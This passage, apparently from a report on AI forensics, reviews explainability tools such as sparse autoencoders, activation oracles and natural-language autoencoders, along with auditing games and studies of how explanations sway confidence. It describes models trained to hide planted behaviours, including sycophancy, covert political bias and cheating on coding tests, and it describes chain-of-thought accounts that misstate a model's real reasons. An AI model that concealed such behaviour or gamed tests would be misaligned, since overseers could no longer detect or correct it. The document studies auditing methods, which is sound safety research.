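Across these studies, explainability outputs are more useful for checking a specific suspected fault than for finding an unknown one. The computer measurements support this more firmly than the human ratings. Saliency maps marked a tag that was in the picture, TCAV detected a tag when somebody tested for tags, and influence rankings revealed a signal when the test picture contained it. The human evidence is mostly a single median rating of 2 from informed users of TCAV.

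This is partly because the user has to choose what to examine. In the X-ray case, the missed fractures came from a new clinic whose images had no tag. An examiner would probably begin with those images, but no map can highlight a tag that isn't there. The revealing images are from the trauma centre, where the model appeared to be working well. Somebody who already suspects the tag knows to look there. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise using pictures that contain the suspected signal and explaining the output for the class linked to it.

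Whether people find a fault also depends on the form of the output. A saliency map can highlight a tag because a tag has a location. It can't represent a blur well, since a bright background could mean that the model uses the scenery, its colour or its sharpness. TCAV can represent a blur in principle, but only if somebody proposes it as a concept to test. Adebayo and colleagues tried to automate this step by having software cut pictures into segments and treat each segment as a possible concept. The software isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

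An open search also produces more false leads. Suppose a sound model has 20 visible features it does not use, and a map has an independent 10% chance of wrongly highlighting each one. The chance of at least one false lead is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. An examiner who already suspects one feature, and checks only that one, has a 10% chance of a false lead. That suspicion probably also has other support, such as the pattern of failures across hospitals, so it starts from a higher prior probability.

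This may be why early demonstrations of explanation methods were so encouraging. In 2016, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. People trusted the model less after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. Alqaraawi and colleagues point out that this was a simple model with an obvious bias. Snow is also easy to recognise as the wrong reason, whereas a scanner setting or a slight blur might mean nothing to the person looking at the map.

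An examiner who expects to see the tag highlighted will often see it even when the model is sound, because the maps of sound models marked the tag too. To reduce the risk of a false finding, the examiner can draw the same map for a model known to ignore the tag, if one is available. It may be better to test the model without the map. Adebayo and colleagues determined which of their models used the tag by adding it to pictures and counting how many answers changed. An examiner who can name the suspected feature and query the model can usually do the same.

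## Tools that read the internals of language models

An examiner can test whether an X-ray model relies on a hospital tag only after thinking of that possibility. A language model could have picked up almost any habit, from flattering its users to favouring one country's interests, and nobody can test for all of them. Researchers have therefore built tools that turn a language model's internal activity into words, hoping to show investigators what to test for.

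These tools work on activations, the long lists of numbers that a model computes for each token at each layer. Collecting activations requires white-box access.

### What the tools take in and return

A sparse autoencoder takes in one activation and breaks it into parts. It has already learned a dictionary of possible parts from a large number of other activations, and it approximates the new one as:

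h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …

Here h is the activation, b is a constant, each d is an entry in the dictionary (a "feature"), and each a is the strength of that feature. Almost all the strengths are zero, so the examiner receives a short list of active features. The features start without names, so a person or, often, another language model reads the texts in which a feature is strongest and writes a label such as "criticism of governments". According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), labelling is the slowest step and makes the process less reliable, because researchers judge a label by how well it predicts where the feature will be active. A label can pass that test even if it doesn't describe what the model uses the feature for.

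An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs from copies of the model under study. The examiner runs the suspect model on some text, saves its activations, and writes a question for the oracle with a row of placeholder tokens in front. At each placeholder, software adds a saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h, after rescaling v to the same length:

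h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

The oracle then answers in ordinary text. It learned to do this from about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions and exercises in predicting the words before or after an activation. The researchers tested the oracles on models with secrets that appeared nowhere in the text. Twenty of these models had learned to help a user guess a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used a model's internals.

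That is a large improvement, but the oracle was still wrong about four times in five. Karvonen and colleagues warn that oracles often answer even when they have little information, because their training did not teach them to express uncertainty. Asking an oracle how sure it is may not help. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites research in which a language model's written confidence gave almost no information about whether its answer was correct, and reports the same problem in oracles. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is also weak evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that a concept can be present in the activations without the oracle being able to put it into words.

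With a natural-language autoencoder, the examiner reads a written description of an activation and doesn't need to ask a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two language models. The verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer when the reconstruction is close to the original. The trained pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

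This training does not require descriptions to be true. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, for example, the description may name a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false details usually fit the general theme, and that a claim repeated at several neighbouring tokens is more likely to be true. An examiner can check a claim about the text by reading it, but cannot check a claim about what the model suspected or planned in the same way.

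*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) reports that as standard training continues, descriptions of a model's internals become more useful for predicting what the model will do but also contain more unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that changes to the method reduced the number of false claims, but that long training can make the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

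### The auditing game

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and investigators who do not know what it is try to find it. Because the behaviour was planted, researchers can check the investigators' findings against a known answer, as they can with planted defects in image models.

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game with human investigators in 2025. Their model had learned about supposed flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its hidden objective was to behave in whatever ways those flaws would reward, including odd ones such as adding chocolate to recipes.

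Four teams investigated. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and did not find it. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the training data.

The game showed that people with enough access can find a planted objective. It is much weaker evidence that reading the internals helped, because the teams with the weights also had the training data. With only four teams, one team's failure could also be due to its members. Later work by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues separated the two kinds of access. They gave AI agents a natural-language autoencoder and asked them to investigate the same model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed without the training data.

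### Fifty-six models with something to hide

A human team cannot play the same game twice, because its members know the answer after the first time. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI investigator in *AuditBench*, since it can start afresh as often as necessary. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model. Each had one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong, giving only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

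The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrated it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to disclose the behaviour. One trained them to imitate answers that didn't reveal it, and the other, called KTO, also penalised answers that did. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting and two ways of concealing them produced 56 models.

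The investigator was an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. At the end it listed ten predictions, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were black-box tools, which change how the investigator prompts the model. One makes the model continue raw text instead of answering in a chat, another makes it write the user's next message, and a third forces it to begin its answer with chosen words. These tools made no difference when the agent had to write the inputs itself. When a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs at a time and collected the replies, success rose to 58.0% for raw text, 53.2% for user messages and 51.6%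 for chosen openings.

The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and steering, which alters a model's activations while it writes. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model:

| Behaviour planted with | Concealment training | Success with white-box tools, compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9%, up from 40.2% |
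| Conversations | Imitation | About 34% in both cases |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Some tools helped much more with individual models than their averages suggest. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, and with chat alone the agent discovered this in 1 run out of 16. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in 8 runs, because features about AI governance and criticism of government prompted it to ask about policy. With an activation oracle it succeeded in 14. But with two of the black-box tools it succeeded in 15, so it did not need the model's internals to find the behaviour.

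The 58.0% may also not carry over to real investigations. Having the model continue raw text worked best on models trained with documents, with success rates above 80%, probably because it led them to reproduce something like those documents. A model that has failed in real use may never have been trained on a description of its own fault. An outside regulator may also have only a chat window, which would rule out the three best tools.

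The benchmark's scoring is a more serious limitation for forensic purposes. A run counted as a success if the right behaviour was among the agent's ten predictions, even if the other nine were wrong. Every model had a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions were to find it, so the benchmark can't measure how often a tool leads to false alarms on models without one. It also can't measure calibration, because the agent didn't attach probabilities to its predictions. The benchmark measures how well a tool helps an investigator get the right behaviour onto a shortlist, but a forensic examiner has to say which behaviour on that list is the right one and how confident they are.

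### Why good evidence did not help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools' outputs without the agent. For example, they asked a language model that knew the planted behaviour whether each output was strong evidence for it. Some tools did well in these tests but did not help the agent. The researchers give three causes for this difference.

- Agents did not use the tools enough, or used them badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered the raw-text tool without a helper, the agent never used it. Agents that could choose the opening words of an answer often chose words the model would probably have written anyway.
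- Noisy outputs drew agents away from better approaches. Some agents received summaries of 50 conversations in which an automated auditor had looked for worrying behaviour. They then questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them tested ideas taken from the summaries. The agent with chat alone discovered a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, compared with 37 for the agent with summaries. Steering models towards honesty did more damage, reducing overall success to 22.3%, because the steered models often confessed to faults they did not have.
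- Agents saw the evidence but did not draw the right conclusion from it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features about the format of programming competitions, yet the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code.

The last cause can also mislead researchers when they judge these tools. Someone who already knows that a model cheats on tests will recognise a feature about programming competitions as a clue. An investigator who doesn't know has to pick that feature out from many others and realise that it points to cheating. A demonstration in which the presenter knows the answer therefore makes a tool look more useful than it will be in an investigation.

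Of the findings here, the false confessions come closest to showing persuasion. They were fluent and specific but wrong, and agents spent their limited time following them up.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

After an incident, an examiner usually knows what the system did and wants to know why. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same kinds of tools help explain behaviour that arose naturally. Their pipeline, CHIVE, samples 30 responses from a language model to each of thousands of prompts, mostly taken from real chatbot conversations. An AI investigator picks out unexpected behaviours, edits the prompt in various ways, and measures how often the behaviour still occurs.

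In one case, Gemma-3-27B, a model from Google, had to explain a short program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function could return. The parameter names had caused the error, which appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the investigator renamed them "a" and "b".

The researchers turned each edit into a claim that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. They left out edits with effects in between so that chance variation would rarely produce a wrong label.

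An AI predictor then read the original conversation and a claim, and stated the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder up to five times. The table gives the area under the curve for 1,294 claims about Gemma. This area is the chance that a true claim received a higher probability than a false one.

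| Predictor | Conversation only | Activation oracle | Natural-language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool helped, and two made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for a second, smaller model. Allowing more consultations did not help, and neither did having another AI model try to improve the prompts and settings overnight.

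The outputs rarely contained the information the predictor needed. Karvonen and colleagues had a language model search the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions for any explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. It found one for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%), although the descriptions often mentioned the feature and the behaviour.

Weaker clues were common. A judge that did not know which claims were true found at least one supporting clue for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so a clue would be weak evidence even by itself. Adding the clues to the predictor's original prediction raised the area under the curve by only 0.001, because they mostly repeated what the predictor had already read in the conversation.

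### Changed answers without better ones

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus 4.8 changed its answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, and more than four in five of these changes were towards "this edit will have no effect". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims but rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gain and loss roughly cancelled out.

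The tool made the predictor accept fewer true claims about causes and fewer false ones (19%, down from 26%), but barely changed its ability to tell them apart (d′ went from about 1.26 to 1.21). In signal detection theory, this is a shift in response bias.

A plausible description can mislead. When a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. The natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as listing famous streamers. Because xQc is one, the predictor wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen him for his fame. In an earlier run of the experiment, the description lowered the predictor's probability for the correct claim from 0.56 to 0.32.

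The tool helped in another case, where Gemma had recommended building a chatbot on a model that cannot generate text. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma was representing this limitation, so the predictor correctly became more doubtful that a reminder about natural-language replies would change the recommendation.

The predictor stated probabilities, so the experiment collected the data needed to compute a Brier score. Karvonen and colleagues measured accuracy and the area under the curve, which don't show whether the tools made the probabilities better or worse calibrated.

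A model's own account of its reasoning can be just as misleading. In another test, a model that writes a chain of thought had to choose two shows from a list and write a story about them. It always included *Phineas and Ferb*, which was at the top of the list, and its chain of thought gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the investigator moved the show to the bottom, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses.

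### Why planted behaviour may be easier to find

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planting a behaviour leaves traces that natural behaviour lacks. If a model has learned to keep the word "moon" secret, that word may be active inside it even when nobody has mentioned the moon. An investigator only has to look for concepts that do not belong in the conversation. The cause of a natural behaviour is often something in the prompt, such as a parameter name, so that concept is expected to be active and does not stand out.

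AuditBench supports this only in part. White-box tools helped when the researchers had planted the behaviour with documents and used the milder concealment training, as one would expect if that method leaves clear traces. The tools had little effect or did harm in the other three groups, although those behaviours were planted too. The training method therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether somebody planted the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues say that such tools clearly helped in earlier auditing games, which overstates AuditBench's results.

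The tasks also differed. AuditBench agents had to discover an unknown behaviour, while CHIVE's predictor knew the behaviour, was given a proposed cause and had read the whole conversation. It did fairly well without help, which left less room for improvement. This is probably not the whole explanation, because in the test with the reasoning model, the tools still did not help when the researchers kept only claims the predictor had been unsure about.

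Supporters of these tools might answer that the tools are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, and that CHIVE did not test this use. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, examined before the model's release, sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the team to training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

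Karvonen and colleagues doubt that the tool was necessary. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked each one ten times for five possible causes. The actual cause was among the first three guesses in all ten lists from Opus 4.1 and in six of ten from Opus 4.5. Across four such case studies, it was among the first three at least 60% of the time. Listing possible causes is easier, though, than knowing which one is right. In the Russian case, the malformed examples in the training data are better evidence than the tool's description or a model's guess.

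CHIVE also includes only behaviours that an edit to the prompt can explain, so an examiner can run the edit and does not need the tools. The tools would be most valuable for questions that no edit can answer, such as whether a model privately suspected that it was being tested. Finding no uplift where researchers can check the answer is a reason to trust a tool less where they cannot, but it does not prove the tool useless there. The result also does not cover methods that trace how a model's weights turn one activation into the next, which might reveal the missing causal link.

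The evidence best fits the view that the usefulness of these tools depends on the forensic claim. An examiner who suspects a hidden behaviour is in a position like that of an AuditBench agent, and may get a useful lead from a tool that reveals out-of-place concepts. When the task is to explain a known failure, the examiner's position is closer to that of CHIVE's predictor, and the results so far give more reason to rely on editing the prompt and running the model again.

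### From AI investigators to human examiners

Some of these findings concern the outputs themselves and should apply to any reader. A human examiner will not find the cause of a behaviour in a description that does not state it either. A clue that only repeats the conversation adds nothing for someone who has read the conversation carefully.

Findings about how investigators use the outputs are less likely to carry over to human examiners. A person who has asked for a tool will probably use it, whereas an agent may ignore one it was given. A human team can also spend days on a case, while the AuditBench agent had to stop after writing 25,000 tokens. A tool's effect depends heavily on who reads its outputs. Opus 4.8 and Gemini-3.1-Pro used the same natural-language autoencoder, which barely affected one and seriously misled the other. The experiment does not show which of them a human examiner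 would resemble.

People may also have more to gain. In Guo and colleagues' terms, a tool's complementary value depends on what its reader fails to work out unaided. Opus 4.8 can read a long conversation without tiring and may notice clues that a person would miss, so a description that is redundant for it could still save a person time or draw attention to the right passage. But the person might also find a fluent sentence about the model's "plan" harder to doubt than a list of numbers. Results from AI investigators can't show which effect is larger.

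Some examiners already give part of their work to AI agents, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. The AI results are direct evidence for that part. An examiner who asks an agent to study a model with these tools should check whether the agent used the tools, what it stopped investigating after reading their outputs, and whether it tested its conclusion on the model.

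## How explanations change a reader's confidence

An explainability output can make a reader more confident because it contains evidence, but also because it offers a reason, sounds technical or fits what the reader already thought. Psychologists studied several of these effects long before they became a concern in AI. Most of the experiments below asked people about an AI's answers or about general facts. Two tested how well people understood a model, and none tested forensic examiners.

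### Reasons without content

In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had experimenters ask people at a photocopier to let them go first. When the experimenters had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when given a real reason (being in a rush), and 93% agreed when given the empty reason that the experimenter had to make copies. When they had 20 pages, 24% agreed whether they were given the empty reason or none, compared with 42% for the real one. People may look harder at the content of a reason when agreeing is a bigger inconvenience, which is somewhat reassuring for forensic work, where accepting a conclusion can have serious consequences.

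In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues tested placebo explanations on 30 people with a prototype app that gave nutrition advice. The placebos produced about as much trust as real explanations. But each group had only about ten people, so the study could easily have missed a difference. It also measured trust rather than confidence in a forensic conclusion.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, ran a larger placebo test with language models instead of people as readers. They trained a model to forecast a household's weekly electricity use. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the SHAP values for 60 forecasts into short narratives and then acted as judges. For each forecast, a judge was given the inputs, the SHAP values and figures on the forecasting model's overall performance. It chose one of four bands for how far off the forecast was, and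 rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

| | Right band | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No narrative | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Narrative about this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Narrative about a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Accuracy did not differ measurably. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text raised confidence, whatever the text was about. The figures are compatible with that, but the rise was statistically significant only for the correct narrative. The rise for the placebo narrative just missed the usual threshold (p = 0.051). The two narratives did not differ significantly from each other, but that doesn't prove they had the same effect.

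### The feeling of understanding

In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described the illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to overestimate how well they understand the way something works. People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain a device or a natural phenomenon. The illusion was weaker for facts and procedures. One likely cause is that people who can name the parts of a system assume they also know how the parts work together. A list of SHAP values similarly gives the reader a name and a number for each feature, but the numbers include the effects of interactions between features without showing them separately.

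Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion in people who used SHAP values. Participants played the part of private lenders, and a model estimated each borrower's risk of missing a payment. The screen showed 16 loan requests in a spreadsheet. Red cells marked details that raised the estimated risk, and blue cells marked details that lowered it. The researchers tested 107 people online and another 40 with a moderator present. Participants rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7 at several points:

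| Rating after | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions alone | 4.33 | not asked |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing out how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| Taking a test on the model's predictions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test asked participants to predict the model's output in eight cases. The online group got 2.66 right on average and the moderated group 2.85. Guessing would have given 1.86, so both groups had learned a little. After seeing their results, the online participants rated their understanding lower than they had before they saw any SHAP values.

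This is among the more relevant experiments for forensic work because participants judged the model, not the borrowers. However, nobody took the test without SHAP values, so the experiment can't show whether the values improved real understanding. The increase from 4.33 to 4.75 also came after extra time with the system, which might have raised the ratings by itself. The fall at the end is partly a reaction to a bad score.

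The drop from 4.60 to 3.95 is more interesting because it happened before anyone received feedback. The moderated group spent about 11 minutes writing their explanations. The online group spent about 7 minutes, and its drop was small and not significant. Examiners who carefully write out how the model produced the behaviour, before they state their confidence, may notice gaps that a chart had hidden.

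### Technical detail that adds nothing

In 2008, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues asked people to rate short explanations of psychological findings, some sound and some circular. The researchers added an irrelevant remark about brain activity to half of the explanations. Readers without training in neuroscience found explanations more satisfying with the remark, especially when the explanations were circular. Students on an introductory neuroscience course made the same mistake, but experts did not.

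In 2015, Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found the effect again, but adding pictures of brains did not increase it. Robert Michael and colleagues had already reported in 2013 that a brain image by itself had little or no influence on how convincing people found a scientific claim. In 2016, Emily Hopkins and colleagues found that irrelevant detail from a more basic science had a similar effect in several fields besides neuroscience.

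These experiments measured satisfaction with an explanation, and none of them involved AI. By analogy, a sentence such as "the attribution converged after 2,048 sampled feature groups" could make a forensic report more convincing without making the finding more likely to be true. The sentence can help a reader check the calculation, but not whether the examiner chose a suitable baseline. The results for brain images also suggest that being a picture may not be enough to make a heat map persuasive.

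### Reading more into an output than it contains

A faithful output can still mislead if the reader draws a conclusion that it does not support. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people, most of whom had little or no knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation for models that diagnosed diseases:

- Feature importance showed how much the model relied on each measurement overall.
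- A decision surface showed how the prediction changed with two of the measurements.
- A counterfactual described a change to the patient's measurements that would alter the prediction.
- Model architecture showed the whole model, which was simple enough to follow by hand.

For each explanation, participants judged one statement about information it contained and one about information it left out. For example, feature importance did not show whether a measurement had raised or lowered a particular patient's risk. The correct answer to the second statement was that it could not be inferred from the explanation.

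Participants were right about the information in an explanation 85% of the time with decision surfaces, 68% with feature importance, 53% with counterfactuals and 50% with model architecture. They recognised what was missing much less often, at best 39% of the time, with counterfactuals. Yet their average confidence in these answers was about 67 on a 100-point scale. If that is read as a probability, they were overconfident by more than 27 points, compared with about 8 points for the information the explanations did contain.

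With feature importance and model architecture, people who wrongly inferred the missing information were also significantly more confident than those who saw that it was missing. The form of the question may partly explain this, because someone who is unsure may choose "cannot infer" as a safe answer and then report low confidence even when the answer is right. Xuan and colleagues found that less confident participants chose this option only slightly more often than others, so safe answers are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

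They also conclude that explanations are more misleading when they are easier to understand. The evidence for this is weaker. People recognised the limits of feature importance and decision surface explanations less often than those of counterfactual explanations. The difference from model architecture explanations, which people found hard to follow, was not significant.

In the X-ray case, a feature importance chart might correctly show that the hospital tag has a large effect across all images. A reader could easily conclude that a tag led the model to miss a particular fracture, even though that patient's image had no tag. The opposite mistake is to take one image's SHAP values as a description of the whole model. In both cases the output is accurate, so checking its faithfulness would not reveal the mistake.

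### Agreement with what the reader already believes

One novice in Naqvi and colleagues' study accepted a prediction because it agreed with a chart the novice had misremembered. Anecdotes like this are common, but there is little controlled evidence about explanations and prior beliefs.

The closest evidence comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 27 master's students visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. Participants chose an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, then saw an AI's answer and could change their own. When the two answers differed, people with the lowest initial confidence switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time, and those with the highest switched 36% of the time. The relationship remained after the researchers accounted for which answers were right.

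This shows that confident people resist an AI that contradicts them, but not that an explanation matching their view makes them more confident. To test that, researchers would have to give the same output to people who already suspect the tag and people who don't.

Someone with strong grounds for a belief can reasonably resist weak evidence against it, but the danger is in judging that evidence more harshly than evidence for the belief. If a method flags defective models more often than sound ones, a flag should make an examiner more confident that a model is defective, and the absence of a flag should make them less confident. An examiner who expects a defect might accept every flag but dismiss the absence of one as a failure of the method, so their confidence can only rise, even when the model is sound.

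### Confidence without accuracy

The puzzle study also measured the effect of showing an explanation after the AI's answer. Some explanations were arguments written by a language model. The others were heat maps made by covering small patches of the puzzle and recording how much the AI's score changed.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Participant alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| With the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
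| With the answer and an explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy by almost 13 percentage points without making them more confident. Seeing the explanation then increased their confidence but not their accuracy. The explanation also did not help people recover from the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was about 34% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, accuracy fell from 65% to 62% after the explanation.

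This result resembles Output A in the 100-model example, with two reservations. The explanation always came last, and no group had another chance to answer without one, so some of the added confidence may have come from thinking about the puzzle again. The five-point ratings were also not probabilities, so they can show that confidence rose when accuracy did not, but not how well calibrated it was.

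Lukassen and colleagues report a similar pattern in their AI judges, in another experiment with the four error bands. All the judges saw the forecast and its inputs, and some received more information:

| Further information | Right band | Mean confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 3.33 |
| SHAP values | 38.3% | 3.41 |
| Performance figures | 39.2% | 3.50 |
| SHAP values and performance figures | 41.7% | 3.81 |
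| Both, with a narrative | 39.2% | 3.92 |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. Mean confidence in wrong answers rose from 3.46 in the first row to 3.90 in the last. This rise can't simply be attributed to the narratives, because most of the increase in overall confidence occurred without them. Overall confidence rose further with the narratives, from 3.81 to 3.92, but that increase was not significant.

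The reported averages imply that confidence in right answers rose even more, from about 3.10 in the first row to about 3.95 in the last. With the least information, the judges were therefore more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. With the most information, they were about equally confident either way, so their confidence was no longer misleading but was still nearly useless for telling whether they were right.

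In a further experiment, the researchers changed the household's recent consumption to implausible values, such as very low figures in winter, and asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges recognised 30% of the forecasts from altered data as unreliable without narratives, but only 15% with them. Lukassen and colleagues call this false reassurance. However, the judges also raised fewer false alarms about ordinary forecasts, 1.7% instead of 5%. By the usual formula, d′, which measures how well they told the two kinds of forecast apart, barely changed, from about 1.12 to 1.09. This calculation is rough because the false-alarm rates come from only ten mistaken judgments. The narratives seem mainly to have made the judges readier to call any forecast reliable. This shift in response bias still matters to an examiner, for whom a missed warning may be much more harmful than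 a false one.

The results apply directly to language models that read SHAP narratives, and only by analogy to people. Both judge models were much less capable than the models available in 2026. Lukassen and colleagues think the effects might be larger in people, who may be more easily impressed by fluent text, but they have not tested this.

### The manner of the advice

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *It Matters How You Say It*, varied how advice was worded. They asked 98 people to judge 40 factual claims as true or false and to say whether they were unsure, somewhat sure or very sure. Participants could then request advice, which they did in 77% of cases, and revise their answers. The researchers prepared the advice in eight styles, which included direct statements of the relevant fact, step-by-step reasoning, probing questions, advice that left out the key detail and advice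 intended to mislead.

Accuracy rose from 56% to 72% overall, so some of the extra confidence was justified. But confidence rose with every style of explanation, including the probing questions, which did not measurably improve accuracy. The style participants liked best surrounded the relevant fact with distracting context, and its effect on accuracy was not statistically significant either, which is another reason not to choose a tool by how much its users like it.

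The study can't establish which style works best. Each style had its own five claims, so a style may have done well only because its claims were easier to correct. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without advice. The advice concerned facts such as the order of presidents, which a knowledgeable reader can check from memory, but few readers can check a statement about a model's internals that way.

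### Trials in which explanations made no difference to confidence

Explanations do not always make people more confident. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), 300 people predicted either whether defendants would reoffend or whether individuals had a high income. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and an explanation. The explanations were "anchors", short rules listing the details about a person that were enough on their own to determine the AI's prediction.

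The AI's prediction improved accuracy on the income task, but adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy further on either task. The explanation did not increase confidence either. Only the group shown the prediction alone was significantly more confident than the group without AI. Each person tended to be right more often when they were more confident.

A larger test of persuasive wording had a similar result. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge a person's income or whether a student would pass a course. Participants saw GPT-4o's prediction either alone or with an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers had predicted that persuasive explanations would worsen accuracy and calibration.

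They found no substantial effect on either. But people followed the AI's prediction more often when it came with a neutral explanation than when it came alone. An exploratory analysis suggested that much of this increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. Extreme persuasion did not increase reliance further, perhaps because readers noticed the exaggeration.

This is important evidence that more persuasive text doesn't always harm judgment. But Marusich and colleagues measured calibration by how strongly confidence was related to accuracy. If an explanation made everyone more confident by the same amount, their calibration would change but this measure would not.

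Some of the disagreement between the trials may come from how researchers compared people. The studies of loan predictions, puzzles and factual claims measured the same people's confidence before and after they saw an explanation or advice. The studies by Alufaisan and colleagues and by Marusich and colleagues compared separate groups. Measuring the same people twice can reveal smaller changes because differences between individuals cancel out, but researchers can also mistake the effect of extra time for the effect of an explanation. The available studies can't show which of these matters more.

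Feedback may also have affected the results. In both trials that compared separate groups, participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they had a chance to correct misplaced confidence. Examiners often never learn whether their conclusions were true. Feedback probably does not fully explain the results, because people who judged the factual claims also received it, and their confidence still rose with every style of advice.

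### Explanations that people can check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues that results vary so much because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the AI's answer. For example, a person may need several minutes to find the way out of a maze but can check a marked route in seconds. In most tasks that researchers have studied, an explanation does not provide a comparable shortcut. Knowing that a model relied on a defendant's age does not help anyone verify whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok argues that for many tasks, no kind of explanation makes the AI's answer easy to verify.

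*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, 2022) treats overreliance as partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of getting the answer right. In the experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard to do alone, because using the explanation was then worth the effort. When the explanation was harder to understand, people used it less and again relied too much on the AI. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

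Cohen and colleagues found the clearest benefit in a second set of tasks, logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. Eighty students each answered ten questions with help from an AI that was right on six. Student accuracy was 48.5% with the AI's answer alone and 72.5% when the AI also gave a written explanation, higher than the AI's own 60%.

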